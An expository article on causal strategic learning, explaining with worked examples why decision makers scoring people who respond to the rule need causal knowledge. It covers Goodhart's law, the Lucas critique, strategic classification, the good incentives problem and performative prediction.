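# Causal strategic learning: why a decision maker needs causes, not only predictors, when people respond to the rule

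## Prediction, causes and people who respond to the rule

Causal strategic learning is a branch of machine learning, with roots in economics and statistics, that studies how to score people who can change what the score measures. A *decision maker*, such as an employer, insurer, university or bank, publishes a *decision rule* that turns recorded facts about a person into a score, and then acts on the score. These facts, such as a test result, a debt or a driving course, are the person's *features*. The *outcome* is the later result that the decision maker cares about, such as college grades, repayment or accidents. The people being scored, called *agents*, want higher scores and can change some of their features by spending time, money or effort. But a feature can predict the outcome well in past data without having any effect on it.

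Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, illustrate this with car insurance. Insurers often charge less to drivers who have taken a driver's education course, and new drivers take the course to get the discount. Perhaps only careful people used to sign up, and a reckless driver who takes the course for the discount stays reckless. Or the course may teach people to drive more safely. Records in which course-takers have fewer accidents fit both explanations. An insurer can forecast claims under its present prices without knowing which is right, but it needs to know when deciding whether to introduce the discount. The discount would reduce accidents if the course makes people safer drivers, but would only lose the insurer money if it doesn't.

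A *causal feature* affects the outcome when someone changes it, while a *proxy* is only correlated with the outcome. An agent's response is usually called *gaming* if it raises the score without changing the outcome, and *improvement* if it raises both.

### The linear model

Much of the theory uses one simple model. Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, set it out for a university that scores applicants. Each applicant has baseline features b, the grades and test scores they would get without special effort. They then put effort a into activities such as studying or a test-preparation course. The university sees only the resulting features:

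x = b + Ma

M is the *effort conversion matrix*. The entry in row i and column j is the change in feature i from one unit of activity j. A single activity can change several features. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, buying a new car raises both the car's safety rating and the amount the insurer stands to lose in a crash.

The rule is a list of weights θ, one for each feature, and the score is the weighted sum θ·x. Effort costs the agent ½|a|², half the sum of the squared efforts, so each further unit of an activity costs more than the last. The agent therefore chooses a to make θ·(b + Ma) − ½|a|² as large as possible. The derivative with respect to a is Mᵀθ − a, and setting it to zero gives the *best response*:

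a = Mᵀθ

Agents put effort into each activity in proportion to how much a unit of it adds to their score. This effort does not depend on the baseline b, so two applicants with the same M make the same effort, however different their baselines.

The outcome is

y = θ*·x + o

where θ* holds the *causal coefficients*. Each one is the change in the outcome when its feature rises by one unit and the other causes stay as they are. The term o collects everything else that bears on the outcome, such as obstacles that a student faces at college.

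Publishing θ moves an agent's features by MMᵀθ. This changes the score by θ·MMᵀθ = |Mᵀθ|², which is never negative, and the outcome by θ*·MMᵀθ, which can be positive, zero or negative. Scores rise under any rule that agents can respond to, so a rise in scores is not evidence that outcomes have improved.

The model makes the strong assumption that agents know the rule and can work out their best response to it. Shavit and colleagues relax this assumption by letting only a fraction of agents respond. The two papers also differ on unrecorded causes. Harris and colleagues treat o as fixed, which suits family background, while Shavit and colleagues allow an action to change some unrecorded causes along with the recorded features, which suits driving habits.

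### One slope, two causal stories

Take one feature and one activity, with M = 1. Let u be something the university does not record, such as the educational support an applicant gets at home, and let ε be luck on the day of the test. The two are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Before anyone responds to a rule, the test score is x = u + ε and the college grade is y = u. The test score has no effect on the grade, so θ* = 0.

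A regression of grades on test scores has slope Cov(x, y)/Var(x) = 1/2. This *predictive coefficient* is correct for prediction, since of two applicants one test point apart, the higher scorer will on average earn a grade half a point higher. It is wrong as an estimate of the test score's effect on grades, because the whole relation comes from home support, u. Home support is a *confounder*, an unrecorded factor that affects both the feature and the outcome. With one feature, and before anyone responds to the rule, the regression slope is always θ* + Cov(b, o)/Var(b). Here θ* is 0 and the second term is 1/2.

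Now the university publishes θ = 0.5, and every applicant responds with a = 0.5. Test scores rise by 0.5, the university's scores rise by 0.25, and grades do not change.

Suppose the university notices that its predictions have become too high and refits its regression on the new data. Everyone's x has shifted by the same amount, so the variance of x and its covariance with y are unchanged. The slope is therefore still 0.5, but the intercept falls from 0 to −0.25. The average squared error, which had risen from 0.5 to 0.5625, returns to 0.5, so by the usual test the model predicts as well as it did originally. Yet each applicant spends effort worth 0.125 and ends up with the same score as if nobody had made the effort. An applicant who stopped alone would be worse off, saving 0.125 in effort but losing 0.25 in score.

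At a second university, applicants' test scores also have variance 2, but y = 0.5x + v, where v is independent of the baseline score and has variance 0.5. Here the test score (or the learning that goes into it) does raise grades, and θ* = 0.5. If all the variables are normally distributed, the two universities' records have exactly the same distribution, with variance 2 for test scores, variance 1 for grades and covariance 1. More records of past applicants would therefore not help anyone tell the universities apart. This is a failure of *identification*, which means that even an unlimited amount of a given kind of data could not determine the causal quantity. Past records of x and y do not identify θ*, whichever regression is run on them.

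The two universities do differ under an *intervention*. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use the standard definition. A causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, and an intervention replaces one of the equations, for instance by setting x to a chosen value whatever u is. An applicant whose x is one point higher has a higher expected u, but raising an applicant's x by one point does not raise their expected u.

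Publishing a rule intervenes on the features indirectly, through people's choices. After the rule is introduced, the average grade stays the same at the first university and rises by 0.25 at the second. Refitting gives a slope of 0.5 at both, so the only evidence about causes is in the intercept, which is −0.25 at the first and 0 at the second. A before-and-after comparison can still mislead, because the new applicants may differ from the old for reasons unrelated to the rule. In later work, the decision maker therefore varies the rule deliberately, in ways unrelated to the confounders, and uses that variation as what statisticians call an *instrument*.

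### Goodhart and Lucas

Economists ran into the same difficulty in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by the quantity of money, and each chose the measure of money that had been most steadily related to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. Some decline was to be expected after the oil shock and inflation of those years, but the economist Charles Goodhart found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen, as he recalls in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018). At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography traces the law's first appearance to his conference paper on British monetary management. Goodhart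 calls the remark a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

This can happen even when the correlation is genuine. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding rings. Suppose ring sales predict births a year or so later, because rings go with weddings and weddings with children. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would still be disappointed, because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying.

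In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that the relations in an economic model change when policy changes, because they come from people's decisions and people take policy into account when they decide. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique. One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In his version, firms produce more when prices are higher than they expected. Suppose inflation has averaged 3 per cent and everyone expects 3 per cent. The data will then show higher output in years of higher inflation, along a stable line. If a government relies on that line and aims for 6 per cent inflation to raise output, people will come to expect 6 per cent and output will return to its earlier level. Provided inflation is no more erratic than before, a new regression will show the same slope with a lower intercept.

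The first university shows the same pattern. Lucas noted that professional forecasters routinely adjusted their models' intercepts after a run of errors, and that this improved their forecasts. He accepted the practice but objected to treating the forecasts' success as evidence about what a new policy would do. He thought that question could be answered only for policies that people understand, so that their reactions can be studied along with the policy.

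Goodhart's word "collapse" fits some cases better than others. At the first university nothing collapsed, because all applicants shifted equally. Suppose instead that half of them cannot respond (M = 0) and the other half respond strongly (M = 2), independently of everything else. Under the rule θ = 0.5, the second half raise their test scores by 2, the variance of x rises from 2 to 3, and the refitted slope drops to 1/3. The decision maker would then see the predictor getting worse. Stable accuracy after refitting is therefore only weak evidence that people are not gaming the rule, because accuracy also stays stable when everyone games it to the same extent.

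### From gaming to effort worth having

Computer scientists first treated the problem as one of defending a rule against gaming. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own many books. If a school admitted pupils on this basis, parents would soon buy books and leave them unread. The paper models the situation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting, and Contestant then alters his features at a cost. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so Contestant will bear any cost under 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

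Suppose the true dividing line is 100 books and each extra book costs 0.04. A family will buy up to about 50 books to get in, so Jury's best reply is a cutoff just under 150. Families who began with 100 or more buy any books they need to reach it, and families who began with fewer find it too expensive. The school therefore admits exactly the pupils it would have admitted with a cutoff of 100 if nobody had bought books. Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can come close to the best achievable accuracy by learning from labelled examples whenever costs have a certain separable form, as they do in the book example. For general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP.

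All this depends on measuring Jury's accuracy against Contestant's *original* features, so nothing Contestant does can alter the right answer, and every response is gaming by assumption. That seems fair for unread books, but an insurer would most like to know whether a driving course makes people better drivers, and the set-up assumes that it doesn't. The same mathematics would support the opposite assumption, that the true classification is recomputed from the features after the change. Every family that reached 100 books would then have become qualified by buying them. Miller and colleagues point out that a function from features to true quality, read in that way, is the strongest possible causal model.

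*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) drops the assumption that all effort is wasteful. In its classroom example, a teacher sees a student's test mark and homework mark. The student can raise both by studying, raise the test mark by cheating, or raise the homework mark by looking up the answers online. The teacher controls only how much each mark counts toward the final grade.

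The weights on the test and homework can determine whether studying is a student's best choice. In an invented example, an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework. If the test is the whole grade, cheating raises the grade by 3 points and study by only 2. With equal weights, study still raises it by 2, while cheating or copying raises it by 1.5. Study is the best use of the student's time at any test weight between one third and two thirds. But if study adds only 1 point to each mark, an hour split evenly between cheating and copying adds more, 1.5 points to each, so no grading scheme that rewards higher marks can make study the better choice.

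Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. If the student cannot swap the desired effort for another that does better on the features, a suitable rule exists. Whenever any rule that never penalizes a higher mark can bring about the desired effort, a weighted sum of the marks can too. The result helps a teacher who already knows how each activity affects each mark and which activities are worth encouraging. Miller and colleagues observe that knowing which activities are worth encouraging is itself causal knowledge. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model contains no outcome from which an evaluator could learn this.

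### Two unknowns

Shavit and colleagues use "causal strategic learning" for the setting in which the rule affects the outcome through people's responses and the decision maker does not know the effects beforehand. The decision maker has to learn how the rule changes the features, which in the linear model depends on M and the cost of effort, and how the features change the outcome, which is given by θ*. Miller and colleagues call these the agent model and the causal model, and knowing one is not enough to work out the other. The two universities above had the same agent model but different causal models. Conversely, a bank might be sure that paying down debt makes default less likely but not know whether giving debt more weight would lead borrowers to pay it down or to move it where the bank does not look. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (2026) extends the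 problem to rules that decide who receives a treatment.

How much of this a decision maker needs to know depends on the aim. To raise outcomes, it needs to know the direction in which changing the weights improves them, MMᵀθ*. This direction combines the two unknowns and can be learned without separating them. To predict well after people have responded, the decision maker also needs to know how baseline features are correlated with unrecorded causes. To design something other than a scoring rule, such as a tutoring scheme, it needs θ*. These aims can diverge even in the smallest case. At the first university, the most accurate rule has weight 0.5 once its intercept has adjusted, while the causal coefficient is 0. No weight on the test score improves grades, and any nonzero weight makes applicants put in effort.

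## A hiring screen: telling improvement from gaming

A software company screens job applicants with a classifier that favours those who contribute to open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and improve. Applicants find this out and contribute more. Miller and colleagues use this case to separate improvement from gaming. If engineers contribute because they are already skilled, the extra contributions don't make applicants more skilled. If people become skilled by contributing, the same rule gives the company better engineers.

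The company may be unable to tell from its records which is true. At the two universities above, the difficulty came from home support, which nobody had recorded. Here it can arise without a hidden factor, because skill may affect contributions or contributions may affect skill. Let X be an applicant's contributions and Y their skill, each measured from its average. In a *skill-first* world, Y has variance 1, and X is Y plus independent noise of variance 1. In a *contributions-first* world, X has variance 2, and Y is 0.5X plus independent noise of variance 0.5. If all variables are normal, the two worlds produce statistically identical records, with the same variances and covariance as at the universities.

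### Structural causal models and counterfactuals

The causal models introduced above are *structural causal models*, in which the equation for each variable has the form

Xᵢ = gᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

PAᵢ stands for the variable's *parents*, the other variables that affect it directly, and Uᵢ is noise, which covers everything the model leaves out. The *causal graph* has an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects. Miller and colleagues allow no loops in the graph. They also assume that the noise terms are independent of one another, so a confounder such as home support has to be a separate variable in the graph rather than part of the noise.

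Applicants already have features when they respond to a rule, and they choose their response based on those features. The company therefore needs to know a *counterfactual*, which is the skill an applicant with these features would have had if the features had been different. To compute it, the company first uses the applicant's actual features to update the distribution of the noise, then replaces the equations for the features the applicant changes, and finally recomputes the applicant's skill.

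Suppose an applicant with X = 2, whose expected skill is 1 in both worlds, raises X to 3. In the skill-first world, Y consists only of its own noise, which averages 1 among applicants with X = 2. Replacing the equation for X does not change Y, so expected skill stays at 1. In the contributions-first world, the noise in Y is independent of X and averages 0, so expected skill becomes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A regression on past records would give 1.5 in both worlds.

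### Improvement as a treatment effect

Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule f brings about as

I(f) = E[Y after the response to f] − E[Y]

The first term is the counterfactual outcome, averaged over all applicants. The rule counts as incentivizing improvement if I(f) is positive, and gaming otherwise. Suppose the company's score is θX and changing X by a costs ½a², so every applicant changes X by θ. Then I(f) is 0.5θ in the contributions-first world and 0 in the skill-first world.

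This makes I(f) a treatment effect, with exposure to the rule as the treatment. Each applicant has one level of skill if the company uses the rule and another if it doesn't, and I(f) is the average difference. Nobody observes both levels for the same person. Because every applicant faces the rule, there is also no untreated group to compare them with, and I(f) is what statisticians call an effect of treatment on the treated.

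The definition is coarser than the words "improvement" and "gaming" suggest. A rule that nobody responds to has I(f) = 0 and counts as gaming, as does a rule that makes people worse engineers. Because I(f) is an average, it can also be positive when some applicants lose. If nine in ten gain 0.2 and the tenth loses 1, I(f) is 0.08. Miller and colleagues therefore also define the quantity for applicants with given features. Neither version subtracts what applicants spend on responding. The two words also reflect the decision maker's point of view, and Miller and colleagues cite researchers who argue that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to gain some control over a rule used to judge them.

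### A proxy that brings improvement

It would be convenient if a company could prevent gaming by dropping every feature that does not cause the outcome, and keeping such a feature does look like an invitation to game. Miller and colleagues show with an example that this test is unreliable. In hiring terms, let X now be the practice an applicant has had, Y their skill and Z their open-source contributions:

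X = U_X, Y = X + U_Y, Z = Y + U_Z

Practice builds skill, which leads to contributions. Contributions (Z) have no effect on skill, so they are a pure proxy for it. The company scores applicants only on Z.

An applicant can change practice by a₁ and contributions by a₂, at a cost of ½aᵀCa, where C is a matrix of costs. Let C = [[1, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.25]]. The applicant then chooses a₁ and a₂ to maximize

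a₂ − ½(a₁² − a₁a₂ + 1.25a₂²)

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives a₁ = 0.5a₂ and 1.25a₂ − 0.5a₁ = 1, so a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 1. Practice rises by 0.5 and skill rises with it. A rule that rewards only a proxy has an I(f) of 0.5.

The applicant practises because the −0.5 in C makes raising practice and contributions together cost less than the sum of their separate costs. Economists call two such activities *complements*. The best response costs 0.5 and leaves a net gain of 0.5. An applicant who only padded their contributions would stop at 0.8, for a net gain of 0.4.

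In general, when C has determinant 1, the response to this rule is a₁ = −C₁₂ and a₂ = C₁₁, and so I(f) = −C₁₂. If C is [[1, 0], [0, 1]], applicants still add one unit of contributions but do not practise any more than before, and skill stays the same. If C₁₂ is +0.5 and the other entries are as in the first example, practice falls by 0.5 and skill with it, perhaps because contributing takes up the time that applicants used to spend practising. The graph, the past records and the rule are the same in all three cases, and only the costs decide between improvement and gaming. (In the linear model above, MMᵀ plays the part that the inverse of C plays here.)

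The causal graph can produce a negative C₁₂. Practice raises skill, and skill raises contributions, so an applicant who practises gets some contributions without padding. Suppose practice and padding each cost half the square of the effort, and one unit of either adds one unit of contributions. The applicant will then do one unit of each, raising contributions by 2 and skill by 1. In terms of total changes in X and Z, this is the case C = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]].

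Workers may also be unable to pad their scores. *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024) studies hiring in a labour-market model that goes back to the economists Coate and Loury. Workers decide whether to acquire a skill, which is the only way they can affect their score on an imperfect test. Suppose the job pays 10, and 80 per cent of skilled workers pass the test but only 30 per cent of unskilled workers do. Becoming skilled then raises expected pay by 5, so everyone who can train for less than 5 does. If training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 20, that is 25 per cent of workers. If the cutoff is so strict that only 10 per cent of skilled workers and no unskilled workers pass, training raises expected pay by only 1, and 5 per cent of workers train.

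The score here is only an effect of skill, as contributions are in the skill-first world, yet rewarding it still raises skill. So the claim that rewarding contributions works only if contributing builds skill is true only when applicants change their contributions directly and cannot also work on the skill. Somerstep and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about the market, that an employer who anticipates the workers' response earns more and gets a more skilled workforce than one who reacts to it. In their simulations of a more elaborate labour market, however, such hiring policies left workers as a group worse off.

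### The good incentives problem

So far we have assumed that the causal graph is known, but a company usually has to find a rule without knowing it. In the *good incentives problem*, defined by Miller and colleagues, the company is given the joint distribution of features and outcome (which amounts to unlimited past records) and the applicants' cost function. It must return a rule with I(f) > 0, or "Fail" if there is none. The rule need not be the best one. Applicants may also respond imperfectly, as long as they obtain some fixed fraction of the best net gain available to them.

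The two worlds at the start of this section show that no procedure can always solve this problem. Suppose changing X by an amount a costs ½a² in both worlds. The records are also identical, so any procedure receives the same inputs in both. In the contributions-first world, it should return a rule that rewards contributions. In the skill-first world, it should return "Fail" because changing contributions doesn't affect skill, so it must be wrong in at least one of the two worlds.

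Theorem 4.1 extends this from a single pair of variables to whole causal graphs. We can often learn from records which variables are directly linked, but not the direction of some links. In the example of practice, skill and contributions, once we know someone's skill, knowing their practice doesn't help us predict their contributions. The same would be true if both arrows were reversed, or if skill caused both practice and contributions. The graph without its arrowheads is its *skeleton*, and finding the arrowheads is part of *causal discovery*.

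The theorem assumes that the variables have bounded values and that it is always possible to improve by changing a cause. An *oracle* for the good incentives problem is an imaginary procedure that always solves it correctly. Given the skeleton and such an oracle, anyone can find every arrowhead by calling the oracle once per link. This kind of proof is called a *reduction* because it turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another.

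To find the direction of the link between contributions and skill, one treats skill as the outcome and every other variable as a feature. One then makes up a cost function in which changing contributions is free and changing any other feature costs 2B, where B is the largest value that any variable can take. Since no score exceeds B, applicants never gain by changing another feature, so they will change only their contributions, if anything.

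The oracle receives the records and this cost function. Suppose skill causes contributions. Then changing contributions can't affect skill, because a causal path from contributions back to skill would create a loop, which the model forbids. No rule can bring improvement, so the oracle must return "Fail".

Now suppose that contributions cause skill. By assumption, some level of contributions would raise skill on average, though that level may depend on an applicant's recorded features. A rule can give 1 to applicants who move to that level and 0 to everyone else. The right level may depend on the applicant's original contributions, which the applicant is about to change. The proof therefore adds an exact copy of the contributions variable that is too hard for applicants to change, so the rule can use the original value. Since a successful rule exists, the oracle cannot return "Fail".

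So "Fail" means that the arrow runs from skill to contributions, and getting back any rule, whatever its content, means that it runs the other way. Repeating the procedure for every link, with a new outcome and new costs each time, gives the whole graph.

### When a cause cannot raise the average

Under Assumption 4.1, improvement is always possible by changing a cause. For every arrow from V to W, some way of setting V, given the other recorded variables, raises the average of W. Miller and colleagues prove that this holds for *additive noise models*, in which each variable is a function of its parents plus noise, provided that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph. With two variables the proof is short. If Y = g(X) + noise and g were constant, X and Y would be independent despite the arrow between them. So g varies, and setting everyone's X to the value where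 g is highest raises the average of Y.

The assumption fails when skill Y equals εX, where X is contributions and ε is independent of X and averages zero. For example, if ε is +1 or −1 with equal chance, applicants with X = 1 have a skill of 1 or −1, and applicants with X = 3 have 3 or −3. Contributions affect the spread of skill but not its average, which is zero whatever applicants do. The oracle correctly returns "Fail", and anyone who followed the reduction would wrongly conclude that skill causes contributions. If the company recorded ε, it could raise the average by asking people with ε = +1 to contribute more and the others to contribute less. Miller and colleagues say the theorem is easy to adapt to graphs in which the assumption holds for only some of the arrows.

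### Costs that contain the causal answer

Several papers on strategic classification avoid the problem by assuming a convenient cost function. Under an *outcome-monotonic* cost, an action has zero cost exactly when it does not raise the agent's expected outcome, and actions that lead to better expected outcomes cost more. An employer who assumed such a function could infer that applicants who had incurred a high cost to change their features had become much better engineers.

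Miller and colleagues prove that constructing such a cost function from data also requires causal discovery. In a similar reduction, they treat one end of each link as the outcome and allow changes only to the variable at the other end. If the resulting cost function is zero everywhere, applicants cannot improve the outcome by changing that variable, so the arrow must point the other way.

A single cost function sometimes reveals most of the causal graph. Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of some features plus noise, and the other features are effects or proxies. For an applicant whose features are all zero, a feature has a positive effect on the outcome if raising it by one unit has a nonzero cost, a negative effect if lowering it by one unit has a nonzero cost, and no effect if both costs are zero. With ten features, this requires twenty evaluations of the cost function.

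Outcome-monotonic costs are also a doubtful description of behaviour, because they imply that gaming takes no money or effort. Families who bought books and left them unread still spent money on them. The improvement in the practice example depended on padding contributions taking effort. If it took none, applicants would meet any cutoff by padding and would have no reason to practise.

### How far the theorem reaches

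Miller and colleagues write that their theorems are "not hardness results per se". They know of no barrier to designing good incentives beyond the ordinary limits on what data can reveal about causes. But they conclude that attempts to design such incentives without any causal reasoning are unlikely to succeed. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, infer from this that some assumption about the causal structure is necessary.

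The oracle in the proof is also much more capable than anything a company needs. It has to give the right answer for every cost function, including artificial ones in which one feature is free to change and all the others are prohibitively expensive, and it has to recognize when no rule would work. A company faces one group of applicants with one set of costs. It might adopt a good rule by luck or by copying a competitor, and its success would not reveal the causal graph. In the practice example, a company that saw skill rise after it began to reward contributions might well conclude, wrongly, that contributing builds skill. The theorem applies to methods that are reliable for every cost function, and does not establish how much causal knowledge one good rule requires.

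For some kinds of data, past records do reveal the causal direction. Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, prove that in most additive noise models the joint distribution determines the whole graph. The normal distributions with linear effects used above are an exception. Suppose instead that X is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and Y is X plus independent noise spread the same way. At every value of X, Y varies over a range of width 2. But X varies over its full range when Y is 0, and has to be close to 1 when Y is close to 2. If Y were the cause and X were a function of Y plus independent noise, X would vary equally at every value of Y, so X is the cause.

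Additive noise models are the class for which Miller and colleagues prove that their assumption holds. Within that class, an employer can often solve the causal problem in incentive design from records. But the method of Peters and colleagues requires that noise is additive and that no unrecorded variable affects two of the recorded ones. An employer has little reason to be confident of that last condition, since ambition or free time could easily affect both contributions and skill.

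Experiments avoid the limit more directly. If the company paid a random half of a group of programmers to contribute more and their skill rose, it would know that contributing builds skill. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) prove in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that N − 1 experiments, each randomizing one variable, are enough to find the whole graph of N variables, so nine are enough for ten variables. If an experiment can randomize many variables at once, about log₂N + 1 are enough, which is four for ten variables. Eberhardt and his coauthors too assume that there are no unrecorded common causes and no feedback, and that each experiment is large enough to show every dependence. A decision maker can also experiment by varying its own rule, as the car insurer in a later section does.

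### Features with several hidden causes

All of this assumes that contributions either affect skill or do not. Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, object that this assumption may not hold. People often can change an observed feature only indirectly, through actions that nobody records. A student can get a higher exam score by studying or by paying someone else to sit the exam. An applicant can add contributions by working on a difficult project or by submitting hundreds of trivial edits. Xie and colleagues argue that calling the observed feature causal or non-causal can be meaningless in such cases, because the same change in it can have different root causes.

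Philosophers had raised the point in general form. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give an invented example in which one kind of cholesterol, LDL, causes heart disease and another, HDL, prevents it, but doctors measure only the total. A person with a medium total has an 80 per cent risk if LDL is high and HDL is low, but a 10 per cent risk if the proportions are reversed. The risk in the whole population is 48 per cent, so a treatment that brings everyone to a medium total could raise or lower it. A randomized trial would give the correct answer for the drug it used, but would not show that another drug with the same effect on the total might do the opposite. The programmers' experiment above has the same weakness, since the result depends on what kind of contributions the company pays for.

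*Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) uses averages to show that even the direction of an effect can depend on what people do. The same can happen in hiring. Suppose that fixing bugs makes people better at debugging, that people who are good at design submit more design proposals, and that the company records only total contributions and overall skill. Contributions raise skill if applicants respond by fixing bugs, but skill raises contributions if they take a course in design. The company cannot choose between the skill-first and contributions-first worlds, because both descriptions are partly true.

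The objection counts against sorting a company's recorded features into causal ones and proxies. It is weaker against the definition of I(f), which depends on what people actually change. The graph can include variables that the rule ignores, as it did with practice, so padding and project work can be separate variables. Specifying their effects and costs makes the question answerable again.

Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, work out such answers for linear graphs. To find how much a unit of effort on one variable adds to the score, they multiply the effects along each path through the graph, add up the paths, and apply the rule's weights. If an agent needs a certain number of points and costs are proportional to effort, the agent does best by putting all effort into the variable that gives the most points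 per unit of cost. Say an applicant is 6 points short, and a unit of padding adds 3 points while a unit of project work adds 2. If each costs 1 per unit, the applicant pads, because passing that way costs 2 in total, while passing through project work costs 3. If the company starts inspecting the code and this raises the cost of padding to 2 per unit, the applicant switches entirely to project work. When costs rise with the square of effort, applicants do some of each, and the ratio of padding to project work is 3 to 2 before the inspections and 3 to 4 after them.

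Efthymiou and colleagues add that a decision maker may not want to reward every causal feature. A better diet and cholesterol-lowering drugs both reduce the risk of heart disease, but a doctor may prefer that patients try the diet first. A graph can show what each action would achieve, but the decision maker still has to choose which actions to encourage.

The fuller graph is harder to obtain because it includes actions that nobody records. Xie and colleagues do without it. In their model, an unqualified person either cheats or makes an honest attempt to improve. Cheating gives them the scores of a qualified person unless they are caught, while honest effort makes them qualified only some of the time. Suppose that 80 per cent of qualified people pass, that half of those who try and fail to become qualified pass anyway, that the employer catches half of all cheats, and that honest effort succeeds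 three times in ten. A cheat then passes with probability 0.40 and an honest applicant with probability 0.59, so cheating is worthwhile only for people who find honest effort more burdensome than cheating by at least 0.19 of the value of the job.

This model has no causal labels, but its success rate for honest effort is a causal quantity, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that measuring it takes controlled experiments. They propose that the decision maker audit a trial population so strictly that nobody can cheat, then count how many people are qualified. If the qualified share rises from 40 to 58 per cent, honest effort has succeeded for 18 of the 60 people in every hundred who were unqualified, so the success rate is three in ten.

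## A score run without experiments: what its records can show

Few decision makers audit a trial population. Most have only the records from ordinary operation, which list each person's features, score and later outcome. How much they can learn from these records depends on whether they kept the same rule throughout or refitted it along the way.

Scores can affect outcomes directly, as well as by giving people a reason to change their features. A lender that expects a borrower to fall behind on payments charges more interest, which makes falling behind more likely. Researchers call a prediction *performative* when it influences what it predicts. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses *outcome performativity* for the case where people's features stay the same and each person's outcome depends on both their features and the prediction made for them.

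### One prediction for each borrower

Let x be a borrower's debt, ŷ the arrears that the lender predicts, and y the arrears that follow:

y = αx + βŷ

Here α is the direct effect of debt, and β is the effect of the prediction, which works through the interest rate. The lender has always used the rule ŷ = 0.5x, and in its records, y = x. One explanation is that α = 1 and β = 0, so the predictions have no effect. Another is that α = 0.5 and β = 1, so half of all arrears come from the interest charged because of the predictions. Any pair with α + 0.5β = 1 fits the records perfectly.

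The lender sees that arrears are twice what it predicted and plans to switch to ŷ = x. If the predictions don't affect arrears, arrears will stay at x and the new rule will be exactly right. If β = 1, arrears will rise to 1.5x and the new rule will again predict too low.

To tell which will happen, the lender would need borrowers with the same debt but different predictions. It has none, because its rule gives all borrowers with the same debt the same prediction. Statisticians call this a failure of *overlap*. Unlike the two universities, this lender has recorded everything that goes into its predictions, so the difficulty comes from the rule rather than from an unrecorded confounder.

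In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove that for any rule that always gives the same prediction for the same features, even unlimited records do not identify the effect of predictions on outcomes without further assumptions. They take the true formula for the average outcome, which depends on the features x and the prediction ŷ, and replace ŷ with the rule's formula f(x). The new formula depends only on x, but it fits every record as well as the true one.

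### Randomness, complexity and thresholds

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then describe three conditions under which the records are enough, provided that they include the predictions. The most familiar is randomness in the predictions. If the lender adds a random number to each prediction, borrowers with the same debt get different predictions for reasons unrelated to them, and the lender can work out β from the difference in their arrears. It can then forecast the effect of any new rule whose predictions fall within the range that similar borrowers have already received.

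Some organisations add such noise to protect privacy. A lender that did this would be setting interest rates partly at random, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation is an obstacle. Randomness can also come from measurement error. Two equally able students may get different test scores, and so different predictions, but an analyst who wants to use this randomness has to know how noisy the test is.

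Random assignment also requires many people when effects are small. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes assigning yes-or-no predictions at random before anyone trains a model, then comparing the outcomes of the two groups. If 10 per cent of people default after one prediction and 15 per cent after the other, the paper's formula gives about 340 people in each group. If the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, it gives about 7,200. At these sizes the true difference only just reaches statistical significance, so a trial would miss it about half the time. A four-in-five chance of finding it takes roughly twice as many people. The comparison also assumes that predictions affect everyone alike, and would miss a prediction that helps some people and harms others equally.

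Even without any randomness, the records can show whether predictions affect the outcome if the rule is more complicated than the direct effect of the features. Suppose the lender knows that debt's direct effect on arrears is linear, and its rule is ŷ = 0.5x + 0.1x². If the predictions have no effect, a plot of arrears against debt will be straight. If β = 1, the plot will curve, and the curve can only have come through the predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call such a rule *overparameterized*, meaning that it is too complex to be represented by the type of function that describes the direct effect.

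This argument depends heavily on what the lender is assumed to know. If debt had a curved effect, the records could look the same with β = 0. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that modern models are often very complex, and they see no reason why the direct effect and the effect of predictions should have similar shapes. But lenders fit their rules to past arrears, so a rule may well be curved because the effect of debt is curved.

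The remaining condition is that the rule sorts people into a few categories. Suppose the lender labels borrowers as risky when their debt exceeds 100. Borrowers with debts of 99 and 101 are nearly alike but get different labels. If everything else changes smoothly at 100, a sudden jump in arrears there must come from the label. Economists call this comparison a *regression discontinuity*.

The comparison measures the effect only near the threshold. Extending the result to debts of 20 or 500 requires assuming that the label adds the same amount to everyone's arrears. The comparison can also fail when people respond strategically. If better-organised borrowers learn of the threshold and bring their debt down to 99, the groups just above and just below it are no longer alike.

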